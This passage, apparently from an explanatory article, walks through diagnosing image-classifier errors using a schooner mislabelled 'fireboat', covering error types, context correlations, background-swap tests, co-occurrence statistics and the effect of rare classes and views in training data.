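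Spurious correlations are more common among artefacts than among organisms. Peychev and colleagues do not say why, but they offer a reason for a similar gap in out-of-vocabulary errors. Pictures of artefacts often contain other objects, many of which are not on ImageNet's list, while the list covers the organisms in its photographs more completely. These extra objects would plausibly encourage spurious correlations too. A monitor usually stands on a desk beside a keyboard and a computer, so a model can learn to predict a computer whenever the other items appear. A close-up of a lizard on a rock contains fewer other objects. The second check fits this account, since unlisted extra objects explain a larger share of apparent errors on artefacts than on organisms.

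However, the program itself may cause part of the gap. Its list of pairs comes from photographs with several labelled objects, so cluttered kinds of pictures supply more pairs, and the sixth check can apply to them more often. The program also checks for fine-grained errors first, and these make up 88% of the errors on organisms, leaving only 12% for all other types.

The list also contains only pairs of ImageNet classes. Peychev and colleagues mention the well-known case of a model calling a cow in the desert a camel, but "desert" is not a class, so the program has no pair that links it to camels. Grass and open water are missing for the same reason. These are typical settings for animals, so the program may well miss many spurious correlations there. The figures support the claim that artefacts suffer more from misleading neighbouring objects, but they don't show whether artefacts suffer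 more from misleading backgrounds in general.

Boats have both problems. They are artefacts, and they often lie beside docks and cranes, which are classes, unlike the sea and sky.

### Four schooners from the 2010 contest

Real schooner errors are hard to find in the papers on error types, but some appear on an old results page from ISI, a laboratory at the University of Tokyo. *ILSVRC2010 annotation results #73001-#74000* gives the recorded label and a system's five best guesses for photographs from the 2010 ImageNet contest. The contest used its own list of 1,000 classes, which differs somewhat from ImageNet-1k. These four photographs are among those labeled "schooner".

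| Photograph | First guess | Second to fifth guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A | schooner | trimaran, catamaran, fireboat, fountain |
| B | schooner | trimaran, catamaran, fireboat, fountain |
| C | trimaran | crane, dock, catamaran, drilling platform |
| D | lynx | cougar, English setter, lion, snow leopard |

The guesses are ranked without scores, so nobody can tell whether "trimaran" beat "crane" narrowly or by a wide margin, or work out the log-odds between two names. The system is also far too old for its errors to indicate how often a current model would misclassify a schooner. The guesses are still useful as real examples to sort into the four error types.

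Photographs A and B have identical lists and may be copies of one picture. Neither is an error, because "schooner" comes first. The lower-ranked guesses include both "fireboat" and "fountain", the two things that the invented harbour example combines. The obvious explanation is spray in the picture, but tall white sails might also look like a jet of water to a simple system, in which case the cue would be part of the schooner. ISI also lists a photograph of a catamaran, a boat with two hulls, whose fourth and fifth guesses are "fireboat" and "geyser".

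Low-ranked labels can also mean very little. "Cap opener", "spider orchid" and "frilled lizard" fill the lower places for a freight car, a hot plate and a wolf spider. They look like default answers that appear when nothing else scores well. "Fireboat" and "fountain" are not among these fillers, but a fourth or fifth place is still weak evidence.

Photograph C is a real error if the label is right. A trimaran is a boat with three hulls and belongs to the same group as the schooner, so both the program and a human panel would probably classify the error as fine-grained. The other guesses, "dock", "crane" and "drilling platform", are all structures that stand in or near water. This suggests that the system was responding to a harbour, but does not prove it. Masts and rigging also resemble the frame of a crane, so that guess could come from the vessel itself, and if a dock is visible, "dock"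 is a correct name for another object in the picture.

The first step with photograph D is to check its label. The contest's list also has a class for covered wagons, with "prairie schooner" as a synonym, so the builders' image search for "schooner" could have returned a wagon on a plain. Workers were supposed to reject such pictures, but they may have missed one.

If the picture does show a sailing vessel, the error fits none of the types well. A lynx is not similar to a schooner, so the error is not fine-grained. It could be out-of-vocabulary only if the picture also showed a cat-like animal that was not on the list. A schooner that looks like a lynx is hard to imagine, and lynxes do not usually appear near schooners. Under Peychev and colleagues' rules, the error would probably count as a "model failure". The 2022 panel had no such category and might have classified it as spurious correlation,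 simply because a lynx resembles nothing in the picture.

The other guesses on the page are a better clue to the cause than any of the types. "Lynx" and "cougar" also appear together among the guesses for a mousetrap, a mitten and a steam locomotive. The system apparently guessed wild cats for various pictures it could not recognise, so the cause may have little to do with schooners. Anyone tracing an error in a current model can look for the same pattern by collecting other photographs that get the same wrong name.

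### From a type to a cause

"Fine-grained" and "out-of-vocabulary" describe how the model's answer relates to the object in the picture. Schooners and yawls look similar, so the evidence from a schooner favours the label "schooner" only slightly, and another small factor is enough to change the answer to "yawl". The error type does not identify that factor, which might be a background that is more common with yawls or a camera angle that hides which mast is shorter.

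Of the error types, an out-of-vocabulary error comes closest to a full explanation. The list had no class for ketches, so the model was certain to mislabel one. It is still unclear why it predicted "yawl" rather than "schooner".

The "non-prototypical" type is a hypothesis that few training images looked like the misclassified one. Anyone with access to the training images can test this by searching for similar ones, but the panel assigned the type by eye.

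"Spurious correlation" is the only one of the four error types named for a cause, and the panel and the program agree on it least. The panel judged that surrounding cues may have contributed to the error, and the program checked whether two labels tend to occur together. Neither tested the cause by removing the cue to see whether the model's answer changed.

For several major errors of this type, Vasudevan and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar training images. In one case, the model had answered "dishwasher" for an image that didn't contain one. Eight of the ten similar images showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. Those images were probably labeled "dishwasher" and, if so, the model learned the error from its training labels.

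In the other case, the model labelled a hammer "shovel". The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in all ten similar images. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. The panel classed the error as a spurious correlation, but it is just as reasonable to call the hammer non-prototypical. A test of the first explanation would move the hammer to a workbench, while a test of the second would lay it flat on the same ground.

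None of the four types covers errors caused by class frequency. This matters little for a model trained only on ImageNet-1k, where the classes are similar in size. In images from the open web, however, schooners may be far rarer than other boats. If a model trained on those images misclassifies a schooner because of that rarity, the error would still be sorted into one of the four types, most likely "fine-grained".

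A type is therefore most useful for choosing the next test. For "yawl", the first things to check are the masts and the camera angle, and for "ketch", the list of classes. The program classifies the "fireboat" error on the harbour photograph as fine-grained, while a person would probably call it spurious, and only changing the picture can settle the disagreement. If the same schooner is labelled "schooner" without the spray, the spray caused the error, whichever type it was assigned.

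## Testing whether the surroundings caused the error

If the spray caused the "fireboat" error, the model should label the same schooner differently once the spray is removed. One can test this by running the model on altered copies of the photograph. Interpreting the results correctly requires some understanding of how the surroundings affect a model's scores.

### Why training rewards context

Suppose a training collection has equal numbers of schooner and fireboat photographs, and spray appears in 80% of the fireboat pictures but only 4% of the schooner pictures (invented numbers again). Among the pictures with spray, there are 20 fireboats for every schooner. Suppose also that haze again hides the vessel in 21 of these pictures, 20 of fireboats and one of a schooner. A network that ignores the spray gives each class a probability of 50%, and its average cross-entropy penalty is 0.69.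 A network that has learned the ratio gives "fireboat" 95%, so its penalty is 0.05 on each fireboat and 3.04 on the schooner, an average of 0.19. Training therefore favours the network that mislabels the schooner. In clear pictures, the rig and hull already separate the two classes, so using the spray reduces the penalty less, but it usually still reduces it.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal whether a model relies on an object's surroundings. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that training and test images share the same patterns, so failures show up only when an object appears in unusual surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) described an early case. According to the summary in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues, 2026), wildlife classifiers did badly at camera sites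 they had not trained on because they had learned to use the background at the old sites as a clue to the species.

In the harbour photograph, the vessel alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for "schooner". Spray that favours "fireboat" by 20 to 1 reduces those odds to 0.15 to 1 (in logarithms, 1.1 − 3.0 = −1.9). If these were the only two classes, the model would return "fireboat" with 87% confidence (1/1.15). With the other 998 classes from the earlier example, its confidence would be about 83%, if the spray raises only the fireboat logit.

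The evidence from the vessel did not change, but it was too weak to outweigh the spray. A schooner whose appearance gave odds of 30 to 1 would have kept its label, because the spray would have lowered those odds only to 1.5 to 1.

### Co-occurrence in vision-language models

Captions can have the same effect on a model like CLIP. A photograph of a fireboat spraying water might have a caption that mentions the fireboat but not the water. Training turns the embedding of the whole image, including the water, towards the embedding of the caption. After many such pairs, the part of the image embedding that comes from the spray points towards the embedding of the word "fireboat".

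Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, put this argument into mathematics. They split the embedding of an image with object $x$ and context $z$ into a part $e(x)$ for the object, a part $e(z)$ for the context, a part $r(x,z)$ for the combination, and a remainder $\eta$. If $t_c$ is the embedding of the class name $c$, the score for that name splits in the same way:

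$$S_c = \langle e(x), t_c\rangle + \langle e(z), t_c\rangle + \langle r(x,z), t_c\rangle + \langle \eta, t_c\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when two arrows point in similar directions. The context term $\langle e(z), t_c\rangle$ can be large even when the object $c$ is absent, as with spray and "fireboat". The combination term $\langle r(x,z), t_c\rangle$ raises the score when an object and its surroundings are a familiar pairing, and stays small when the pairing is new. When a schooner appears in front of spray, the spray therefore adds to the score of "fireboat", while the unfamiliar pairing adds little to the score of "schooner".

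Peng and colleagues then derive how CLIP's training objective changes these terms. The more often an object and a context appear together, the more strongly training increases their combination term and the similarity between the context and the object's name. They measure the association by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,z) = \ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

Here $p(x,z)$ is the share of images that contain both, and $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ are the shares that contain each. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs has 100 with fireboats, 100 with schooners and 200 with spray. If spray were unrelated to the vessel, it would appear in about 2 photographs of each vessel. Instead it appears in 80 fireboat photographs, 40 times the chance level, and 4 schooner photographs, twice the chance level. The PMI is $\ln 40$, or 3.7, for fireboat and spray, and $\ln 2$, or 0.7, for schooner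 and spray. The difference is $\ln 20$, or 3.0, which equals the context term in the harbour example. Anyone with access to the training images or captions can therefore estimate that term by counting.

The derivation shows the direction in which training pushes a model but not how large the effect is in a finished one, and it assumes that every image divides neatly into one object and one scene. Peng and colleagues also report that, on photographs balanced by gender, the difference in CLIP's accuracy between images of women and men correlated with the PMI between each gender and the surrounding objects. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how often concepts appear together in the training data and how accurately CLIP recognises them. The correlation persists in multimodal language models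 that use CLIP to process images. However, the CLIP experiments relied partly on generated images, and an image generator may draw unusual combinations badly, which would also lower accuracy on rare pairs.

Contrastive training may still leave a model less dependent on context than ordinary training does. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures that contain a misleading cue but not the class itself, including 50 cases from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP was misled less than linear classifiers were, and larger versions were misled less than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing. Harbours have both cranes and names painted on hulls, so it makes sense to check for these before attributing a CLIP error there to the spray.

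### Swapping the background

The most direct test keeps the vessel and changes the background. For the harbour photograph, this means cutting out the schooner and pasting it onto grey water in one copy, in front of spray from another photograph in a second, and back exactly where it was in a third. If the label changes on the third copy, the editing itself has affected the model, and the results from the other two can't be trusted.

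The log-odds of "schooner" against "fireboat" are more informative than the label. If changing the background from the harbour to grey water raises them by 3.0, from −1.9 to 1.1, this would establish that the surroundings caused the error. It would not establish which part of them did, since the quay and the light changed along with the spray. A further copy with only the spray painted out can show whether the spray was responsible. If the label stays "fireboat" on every background, the cause probably lies in the vessel or in something cut out with it, such as spray in front of the hull. With a multimodal language model, the tester has to count how often the model gives each name over repeated runs instead.

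In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) made such swaps with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, using the image editor Emu2 to place every object in 20 settings, from a beach to a living room. On the resulting 33,000 pictures, a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels (a bird). The average is therefore a poor guide to any one class, and schooners were not tested, since the only vessel among the 33 classes was a submarine.

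Some settings were associated with particular labels. Pictures with a railway track were often labelled "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object had nothing to do with trains. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the many training images that show trains and tracks together, though they present it as a qualitative observation. An image editor that has to draw a railway track may also draw a train, in which case the label correctly names something in the picture. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore look at the edited images before scoring them.

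Accuracy can fall after a background swap even if the new background didn't supply the wrong name. To check whether the background is responsible for an error, Agarwal and colleagues developed a method that groups similar patches of an image and blocks one group at a time from contributing to CLIP's embedding. The more this lowers the embedding's similarity to the predicted name, the more that group mattered. They call an error background-driven if the regions that mattered overlap more with the background than with the object.

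By this measure, the background caused only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 15.6% on the swapped ones. Confusion between similar-looking classes accounted for 46.6% of errors on ImageNet. Agarwal and colleagues also examined CounterAnimals, which contains photographs of animals in common and rare settings. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the photographs in common settings and 46.6% of those in rare ones, but the background caused a similar share of the errors in each set, 6.23% and 7.26%. They conclude that differences in pose, distance and viewpoint explain much of the gap in error rates.

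These figures are a reason not to blame the background for every puzzling error, but they probably understate its role. The method counts an error as background-driven only when the background supports the wrong name. If someone moves a schooner from the sea to a lawn and the label changes to "yawl", the method would attribute the error to the object, because a lawn does not suggest a yawl. Yet the model may have relied on the sea, or on the familiar pairing of schooner and sea, to choose correctly between two similar vessels. Swapping the background can reveal this dependence, which a map of the regions behind the wrong answer cannot show.

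### Showing the object alone

Removing the background without replacing it tests whether the object's appearance is enough for the model to label it correctly. If the label on a blank field is "schooner", the model can recognise this vessel from this angle, and something in the harbour must have outweighed the vessel's appearance. If the label is still "fireboat", the spray was not necessary for the error. A different label, such as "paper towel", may be a reaction to the blank field, which is itself an unusual background. Agarwal and colleagues note that the result depends on whether the tester fills the gap with black, noise or blur, so it is worth trying at least two.

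Many testers crop the picture instead. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) used an object detector to crop photographs before classifying them. On the oddly placed objects in ObjectNet, this raised a supervised classifier's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%, while cropping to the centre of each picture raised it to 37.5%. Both crops removed some background but also enlarged the object, so the gains can't be credited to the missing background alone. Blanking the background while keeping the schooner at its original size avoids this problem.

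Some kinds of model depend on the background much more than others. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator whose original task is to remove noise from pictures that match a written description. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it, has the generator predict that noise under each candidate name, and picks the name with the smallest prediction error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP on 20 ImageNet classes.

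| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by about 15 and 19 points, and OpenCLIP's by 5.5 and 7.4. In their text, Fathi and colleagues report a drop of about 2 points for OpenCLIP, which does not match their table. They attribute the difference between the models to the scoring rule. The prediction error is a sum over the whole picture, so a large background counts for more than a small object. The text network cannot explain the difference because both models use the same one. But their image networks differ, so the scoring rule may not be the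 only cause.

For these 20 classes, OpenCLIP lost only 0.4 points when the background was missing, but considerably more when the background conflicted with the object. It can therefore classify a schooner correctly on a blank background and still misclassify it in front of a fountain. Both models also improved when the background was regenerated from the class name, presumably because the generator produced the setting that usually goes with that name.

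### Showing the background alone

The reverse test removes the schooner and fills the hole with water and sky. If "fireboat" still scores far above "schooner", the surroundings are enough to produce that preference. The test should again compare these two logits rather than rely on the top label, because "fountain" would be a correct answer for the edited picture. Even a strong preference for "fireboat" does not prove that the background caused the original error, since the model might have given the vessel the same label without it, so the background-only result needs to be read together with the swap.

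Dalal and colleagues ran background-only tests on eight collections of farm and plant photographs. They trained four convolutional neural networks on whole pictures, then gave them only 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and centre of the test pictures. If the networks had learned only about crops and weeds, they should have done no better than chance on corners that showed soil or sky.

They did better than chance on six of the eight collections. The effect was largest on the four below. Dalal and colleagues then repeated the test on those four with equal numbers of pictures from each class.

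| Collection | Chance | Whole pictures | Patches | Patches, classes balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Two networks at chance, two above |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | All four networks above chance |
| Cassava | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | One network clearly above chance, one slightly |

On DeepWeeds, a network classified scraps of background with 51.7% accuracy, but the apparent effect of context disappeared when the classes were equally common. A network that labels every patch with the most common class will be right as often as that class occurs. In terms of the log-odds formula, the original result reflected class frequency rather than context. OpenSprayer kept most of its effect after balancing, which is much better evidence that its backgrounds differ between the classes.

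The patches are also a weak test because those from the centre may show part of the plant, and a 20-pixel patch enlarged to fill the network's input looks unlike anything in training. On the Oxford 102 flower collection and the plant-disease collection PlantDoc, the networks scored close to chance. They may have relied on the plants, or the patches may have been too small to keep the background information they normally use.

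A model that labels one empty harbour "fireboat" may simply default to that label when an image contains little information. Running the model on a plain grey image as well helps to identify such a default. A better test uses many backgrounds, half from schooner photographs and half from fireboat photographs, and checks whether the model's scores for the two labels differ between the halves.

### Changing the neighbouring objects

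Surroundings include other objects as well as scenery, and a tester can change these one at a time. In the harbour, the tester could turn off the fountain but leave its basin, or replace the whole fountain with a crane. If the label returns to "schooner" in both cases, the water jet is the likely cause of the error. If it returns only when the whole fountain is replaced, the fountain as an object may matter more than its spray.

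A program can help choose which nearby objects or settings to test in a large collection of images. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to describe each picture, extracts the objects and settings from the descriptions, and then looks for those that a vision-language model associates with a given name. The resulting list could include a cue that nobody thought to look for, but testing whether any of these cues causes the error still requires altering a picture.

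Gairola and colleagues measured the effect of neighbours across much of current image recognition. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked every instance of 80 kinds of object. For each pair of kinds $c_i$ and $c_j$, they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(c_i,c_j) = \frac{\ln\left[p(c_i,c_j)\,/\,p(c_i)\,p(c_j)\right]}{-\ln p(c_i,c_j)}$$

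The numerator is the PMI from before. Dividing by $-\ln p(c_i,c_j)$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, which makes common and rare objects comparable. Zero means the two objects appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means neither ever appears without the other.

With the invented counts above, fireboat and spray appear together in 80 of 10,000 photographs, so $p(c_i,c_j)$ is 0.008 and the denominator is 4.83. Their NPMI is 3.69 / 4.83, or 0.76. Schooner and spray appear together in 4 photographs, so their NPMI is 0.69 / 7.82, or 0.09. Spray is therefore a strongly typical context for a fireboat and a nearly neutral one for a schooner. In COCO, a microwave is a typical context for a toaster and a car is an atypical one. Toasters and giraffes never appear together, so their NPMI is undefined.

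Gairola and colleagues treated each kind of object as an anchor and ranked its possible partners by NPMI, labeling the top fifth typical and the bottom fifth atypical. They put a test photograph in the typical set if it showed the anchor with at least one typical partner and no atypical ones, and in the atypical set if it showed the anchor with at least one atypical partner and no typical ones. The gap is the model's score on the typical set minus its score on the atypical set.

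| Model | Kind | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | detector with a fixed list of names | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L | larger version of the same detector | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | detector that accepts any written name | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | network trained on unlabelled images, plus a simple classifier | 8.6 |
| CLIP | vision-language model | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | vision-language model | 11.0 |

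They also found a gap in a fifth family, multimodal language models, represented by LLaVA-OneVision. The families use different scoring methods, so the table can't show that OpenCLIP depends on context twice as much as the larger Co-DINO. Models within a family can be compared. OpenCLIP has a larger gap than CLIP, even though it trained on about five times as many image-text pairs. The larger Co-DINO still has a gap, but it is smaller than that of the ResNet-50 version.

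More data of the same kind is unlikely to help much if it repeats the same associations. The evidence on model size is more favourable, and *From What to How* also found that larger CLIP models resist misleading cues better. Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller benefit. On their swapped backgrounds, the very large ViT-bigG was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original ViT-B/16. The background caused 17.8% of ViT-bigG's errors and 15.6% of ViT-B/16's. That amounts to background-driven errors on about 6.8% and 7.5% of all pictures, respectively. The larger model made slightly fewer of these errors, mostly because it made fewer errors overall.

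Real photographs may differ in more than their surroundings. A cow pictured beside a clock may also differ from one beside a bird in size, lighting or how much of the animal is visible, and these differences could explain the errors. One of Gairola and colleagues' results makes this a serious possibility. They tested the smaller Co-DINO, after standard training on COCO, on photographs from another collection, Objects365. The gap was 2.4 points when they ranked partners by their frequencies in COCO, and 4.6 points when they used the frequencies in Objects365. If the detector had simply learned which objects go together in COCO, the COCO ranking should have produced the larger gap. The Objects365 ranking may be a better measure of what is usual in those photographs, but some atypical pictures may also be harder for other reasons.

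To control for such differences, Gairola and colleagues generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 synthetic scenes. Each has an anchor and up to five partners, which are either all typical or all atypical. A program chooses the objects, a language model usually plans the layout and writes a description, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws the scene. Other models then check that every intended object is present and look for unintended ones. Only 44.6% of the drawn scenes passed.

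An atypical background alone made almost no difference to a version of DINOv3 that had received further training on COCO. Without partners, it scored 91.3 on scenes with a typical background and 92.0 on scenes with an atypical one. Adding four atypical partners nearly halved its score, to 48.0, while with four typical partners it scored 88.6. For the DINOv3 version in the table, the gap between typical and atypical scenes reached 37.2 points with four partners. The gap also grew with the number of partners for CLIP and OpenCLIP. For the smaller Co-DINO it levelled off at about 8 points with two partners, and for LLaVA-OneVision it was smaller and did not grow.

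An image generator might draw unusual combinations of objects badly, making the anchors hard for anyone to recognise. To check this, Gairola and colleagues asked people who did not know the purpose of the scenes to list every object they could identify. People found the anchor in 98.3% of scenes without partners and 97.3% of scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO, while the further-trained DINOv3 found it in 98.0% and 67.0%. In a separate check of 330 scenes, the pass rates of typical and atypical pictures on four measures of quality differed by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and neither kind was consistently better. Both checks used an earlier, less thoroughly filtered version of the benchmark, so the pictures may still contain defects that confuse only a model.

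This is strong evidence that unfamiliar neighbours can cause errors, though it comes from scenes far stranger than a schooner near a fountain. It also concerns models that must find every object in a scene, whereas the model in the harbour example had to choose one name. A further test for that photograph is to change the vessel as well as the neighbour. Suppose a fireboat on grey water gives log-odds of −3.0. If the spray carries the same weight whatever the vessel, adding the fountain should lower this to −6.0, the same fall of 3.0 as for the schooner. A fall to −8.0 would suggest that the model gives extra weight to the familiar combination of fireboat and spray, as Peng and colleagues' combination term describes. The simple sum of object and context would then be inaccurate for this model.

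### When context is necessary

Even if a test proves that the spray caused the error, it doesn't follow that the model should ignore surroundings. If a schooner is a speck on the horizon, its masts are invisible and its shape may fit several kinds of vessel equally well. The object's appearance then gives odds close to 1 to 1 between any two of them, and most of the evidence comes from the setting.

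Janouskova and colleagues object to treating every link between an object and its background as spurious. They give the example of a spectacled bear whose surroundings help to identify it because its facial markings are partly hidden. In another example, CLIP labelled a close crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80%. Context can also mislead the model. CLIP recognised an apple in a close crop with 99% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%.

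In their measurements, the effect of cropping to the object likewise depended on the dataset. Cropping lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy from 82.12% to 77.15% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and from 74.40% to 57.33% on Hard ImageNet, a selection in which objects and backgrounds are strongly linked. Cropping helped on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately hard photographs. It raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a supervised classifier, from 10.36% to 29.99% on that set, but lowered it by 0.12 points on ordinary ImageNet.

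Some of the loss on Hard ImageNet came from automatic crops that missed the object, rather than from missing context. When Janouskova and colleagues used the correct label to find the object and combined that crop with the full picture, accuracy was higher than with the full picture alone. They also describe an earlier experiment that gives better evidence for the value of backgrounds. In it, Taesiri and colleagues used part of ImageNet to train one classifier on objects and another on backgrounds. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

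Agarwal and colleagues extended the scene around each object so that the object took up less of the image. CLIP's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. In one pair of pictures, CLIP correctly identified an African elephant near a railway track but labelled a smaller version of the same elephant "freight car". Giving more weight to the track was reasonable when the elephant was so small, since small shapes on railway tracks are more often freight cars than elephants. Relying on the background is much harder to justify when a schooner fills the frame.

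## Testing whether the object or the view was rare in training

If the model still labels the schooner "fireboat" on plain grey water, the surroundings cannot be the whole cause. The model may have trained on too few photographs like this one, either because schooners were rare in the training data or because they were common but seldom shown this way, for example with their sails down, from above, or under construction without masts.

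The classes in ImageNet-1k are similar in size, so rare classes explain few of the errors made by a model trained only on that dataset. Rare views can still matter a great deal. If 1% of 1,300 schooner photographs show the vessel from above, the model has only 13 examples of that view. Image collections from the open web or from deployed cameras tend to have both rare classes and rare views.

### What rarity does to the scores

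Suppose a port trains its own model on 1,000 photographs of fireboats and 100 of schooners (these and the other harbour numbers below are invented). The frequency term for schooner against fireboat is $\ln(100/1000)$, or −2.3. On grey water the vessel's appearance still favours "schooner" by 3 to 1, which contributes $\ln 3$, or 1.1, but the total is now 1.1 − 2.3 = −1.2. The odds fall to 0.3 to 1, so with only these two classes the model gives "schooner" a probability of 23%.

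Spray that favours "fireboat" by 20 to 1 lowers the odds again, to 0.015 to 1, which gives "schooner" a probability of 1.5%. Either factor alone would have changed the label, so removing the spray would not correct it. Someone who tested only the background might wrongly conclude that the spray had no effect, even though removing it would raise the log-odds of "schooner" by 3.0.

An atypical view changes the first term of the formula, the evidence from the object. From above, a schooner looks like a narrow deck with a few lines across it. If that shape appears in 1% of schooner photographs and 3% of fireboat photographs, the vessel's appearance favours "fireboat" by 3 to 1, even when the classes are equally common.

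The formula describes a model that has learned all these proportions correctly, but a network trained on few examples often learns them badly. Suppose 4% of schooner photographs contain spray, as in the earlier example, but the port has only 25 schooner photographs. The chance that none of them contains spray is 36% ($0.96^{25}$). If none does, training never penalises the network for treating spray as proof that the vessel is not a schooner, so the context term can become much more negative than −3.0. With 250 photographs, the chance that none contains spray is about 1 in 27,000.

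Having few schooners in training also limits what the network learns about them. If all 25 have white sails, the network may mistake a red-sailed schooner for something else. Logit adjustment can separate this effect from the bias toward common classes. With 25 schooners and 1,000 fireboats, it adds $\ln(1000/25)$, or about 3.7, to the schooner logit relative to the fireboat logit. If the label is still wrong after the correction, class frequency alone does not explain the error.

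### Counting the training examples

The first check is to count the training examples of each class. This takes a minute for a labelled collection, and the counts can be very uneven. In *GLSD*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a collection of 152,576 ship images from ports around the world, with 212,357 ships marked by hand in 13 classes. They trained nine detectors on it and scored each class by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how reliably a detector finds, outlines and names the ships. The table gives the range of scores across the nine detectors for eight of the classes.

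| Class | Ships marked | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ship | 54,206 | 50.3–53.4 |
| General cargo ship | 30,460 | 24.6–28.0 |
| Warship | 13,435 | 42.7–46.7 |
| Sailing boat | 11,525 | 47.0–49.5 |
| Speed boat | 7,108 | 9.2–11.3 |
| Barge | 6,099 | 3.8–5.7 |
| Ore carrier | 5,919 | 32.2–44.1 |
| Oil carrier | 3,046 | 16.5–21.2 |

Passenger ships outnumber oil carriers by almost 18 to 1, which gives a frequency term of −2.9. Schooners have no class of their own here, but if one sailing boat in ten were a schooner, passenger ships would outnumber schooners by 47 to 1, and the term would be −3.9.

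Something besides frequency clearly affects the scores. Barges and ore carriers are about equally rare, yet ore carriers score at least six times as high. For the detector PAA, the rank correlation between count and score across all 13 classes is about 0.6, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. Shao and colleagues suggest that barges do badly because they are rare and look like ore carriers, while warships do well because they look distinctive. The resemblance should hurt ore carriers too, so it can't be the full explanation. Some of the images come from fixed cameras in one Chinese port, and an earlier collection from those cameras had a class for ore carriers but none for barges. Ore carriers may have been easier to detect because the training and test images show them from the same few viewpoints.

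Counting training examples of an object is harder for a vision-language model, which learns from captions instead of class labels. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted how often ImageNet's classes appear in LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They used a language model to list synonyms of each class name, then searched the captions for them. Because a search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, they used a second language model to remove captions that used the word in another sense.

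Captions that mention "schooner" need the same filter, because they can be about a beer glass or a covered wagon. Suppose 4,000 captions mention "fireboat" and 1,000 mention "schooner", but only 400 of the "schooner" captions are about sailing vessels. The raw counts give a ratio of 4 to 1 and a frequency term of −1.4. After filtering, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the term is −2.3. Even a filtered count is approximate. Parashar and colleagues adjusted their definitions until at least 85% of the captions they kept in a small sample were relevant, but they could not measure how many relevant captions they had missed. Many captions also don't mention everything in the picture.

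The tail was the least frequent 20% of classes. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M was right 55.2% of the time on ImageNet's tail and 64.8% on the other classes. Training on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large, raised these figures to 61.0% and 68.0%. The extra data helped the tail more, but a gap of 7 points remained. CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. The multimodal model GPT-4V also failed to recognise a night snake.

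CLIP's cap of 20,000 pairs per search query limits the number of photographs of common subjects but doesn't add any of rare ones. Parashar and colleagues looked at the published query counts for MetaCLIP, a similar model built with the same cap. Each query matched about 1,200 pairs on average, and more than half matched fewer than 50.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, made a broader count, searching for 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair for a concept only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the object in the image. Both checks matter because captions often don't match their images. In one collection, the caption and image had none of these concepts in common in 36% of the pairs.

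Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency in the training data. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 8 points, adding the next 8 takes another 9,000 examples. The pattern held for CLIP models of several designs. It also held after the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images were removed from a set of 200 million, so near-copies don't fully explain it. Models trained entirely on generated images and captions showed the same pattern.

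Rarity could cause errors in at least two ways, and the pattern doesn't show which is responsible. The model's score for a class could include a frequency term that falls by 2.3 with every tenfold drop in training examples, so that each drop leads the model to misclassify more borderline photographs. The model could also learn a less accurate boundary between classes when it has fewer examples, which could produce much the same curve.

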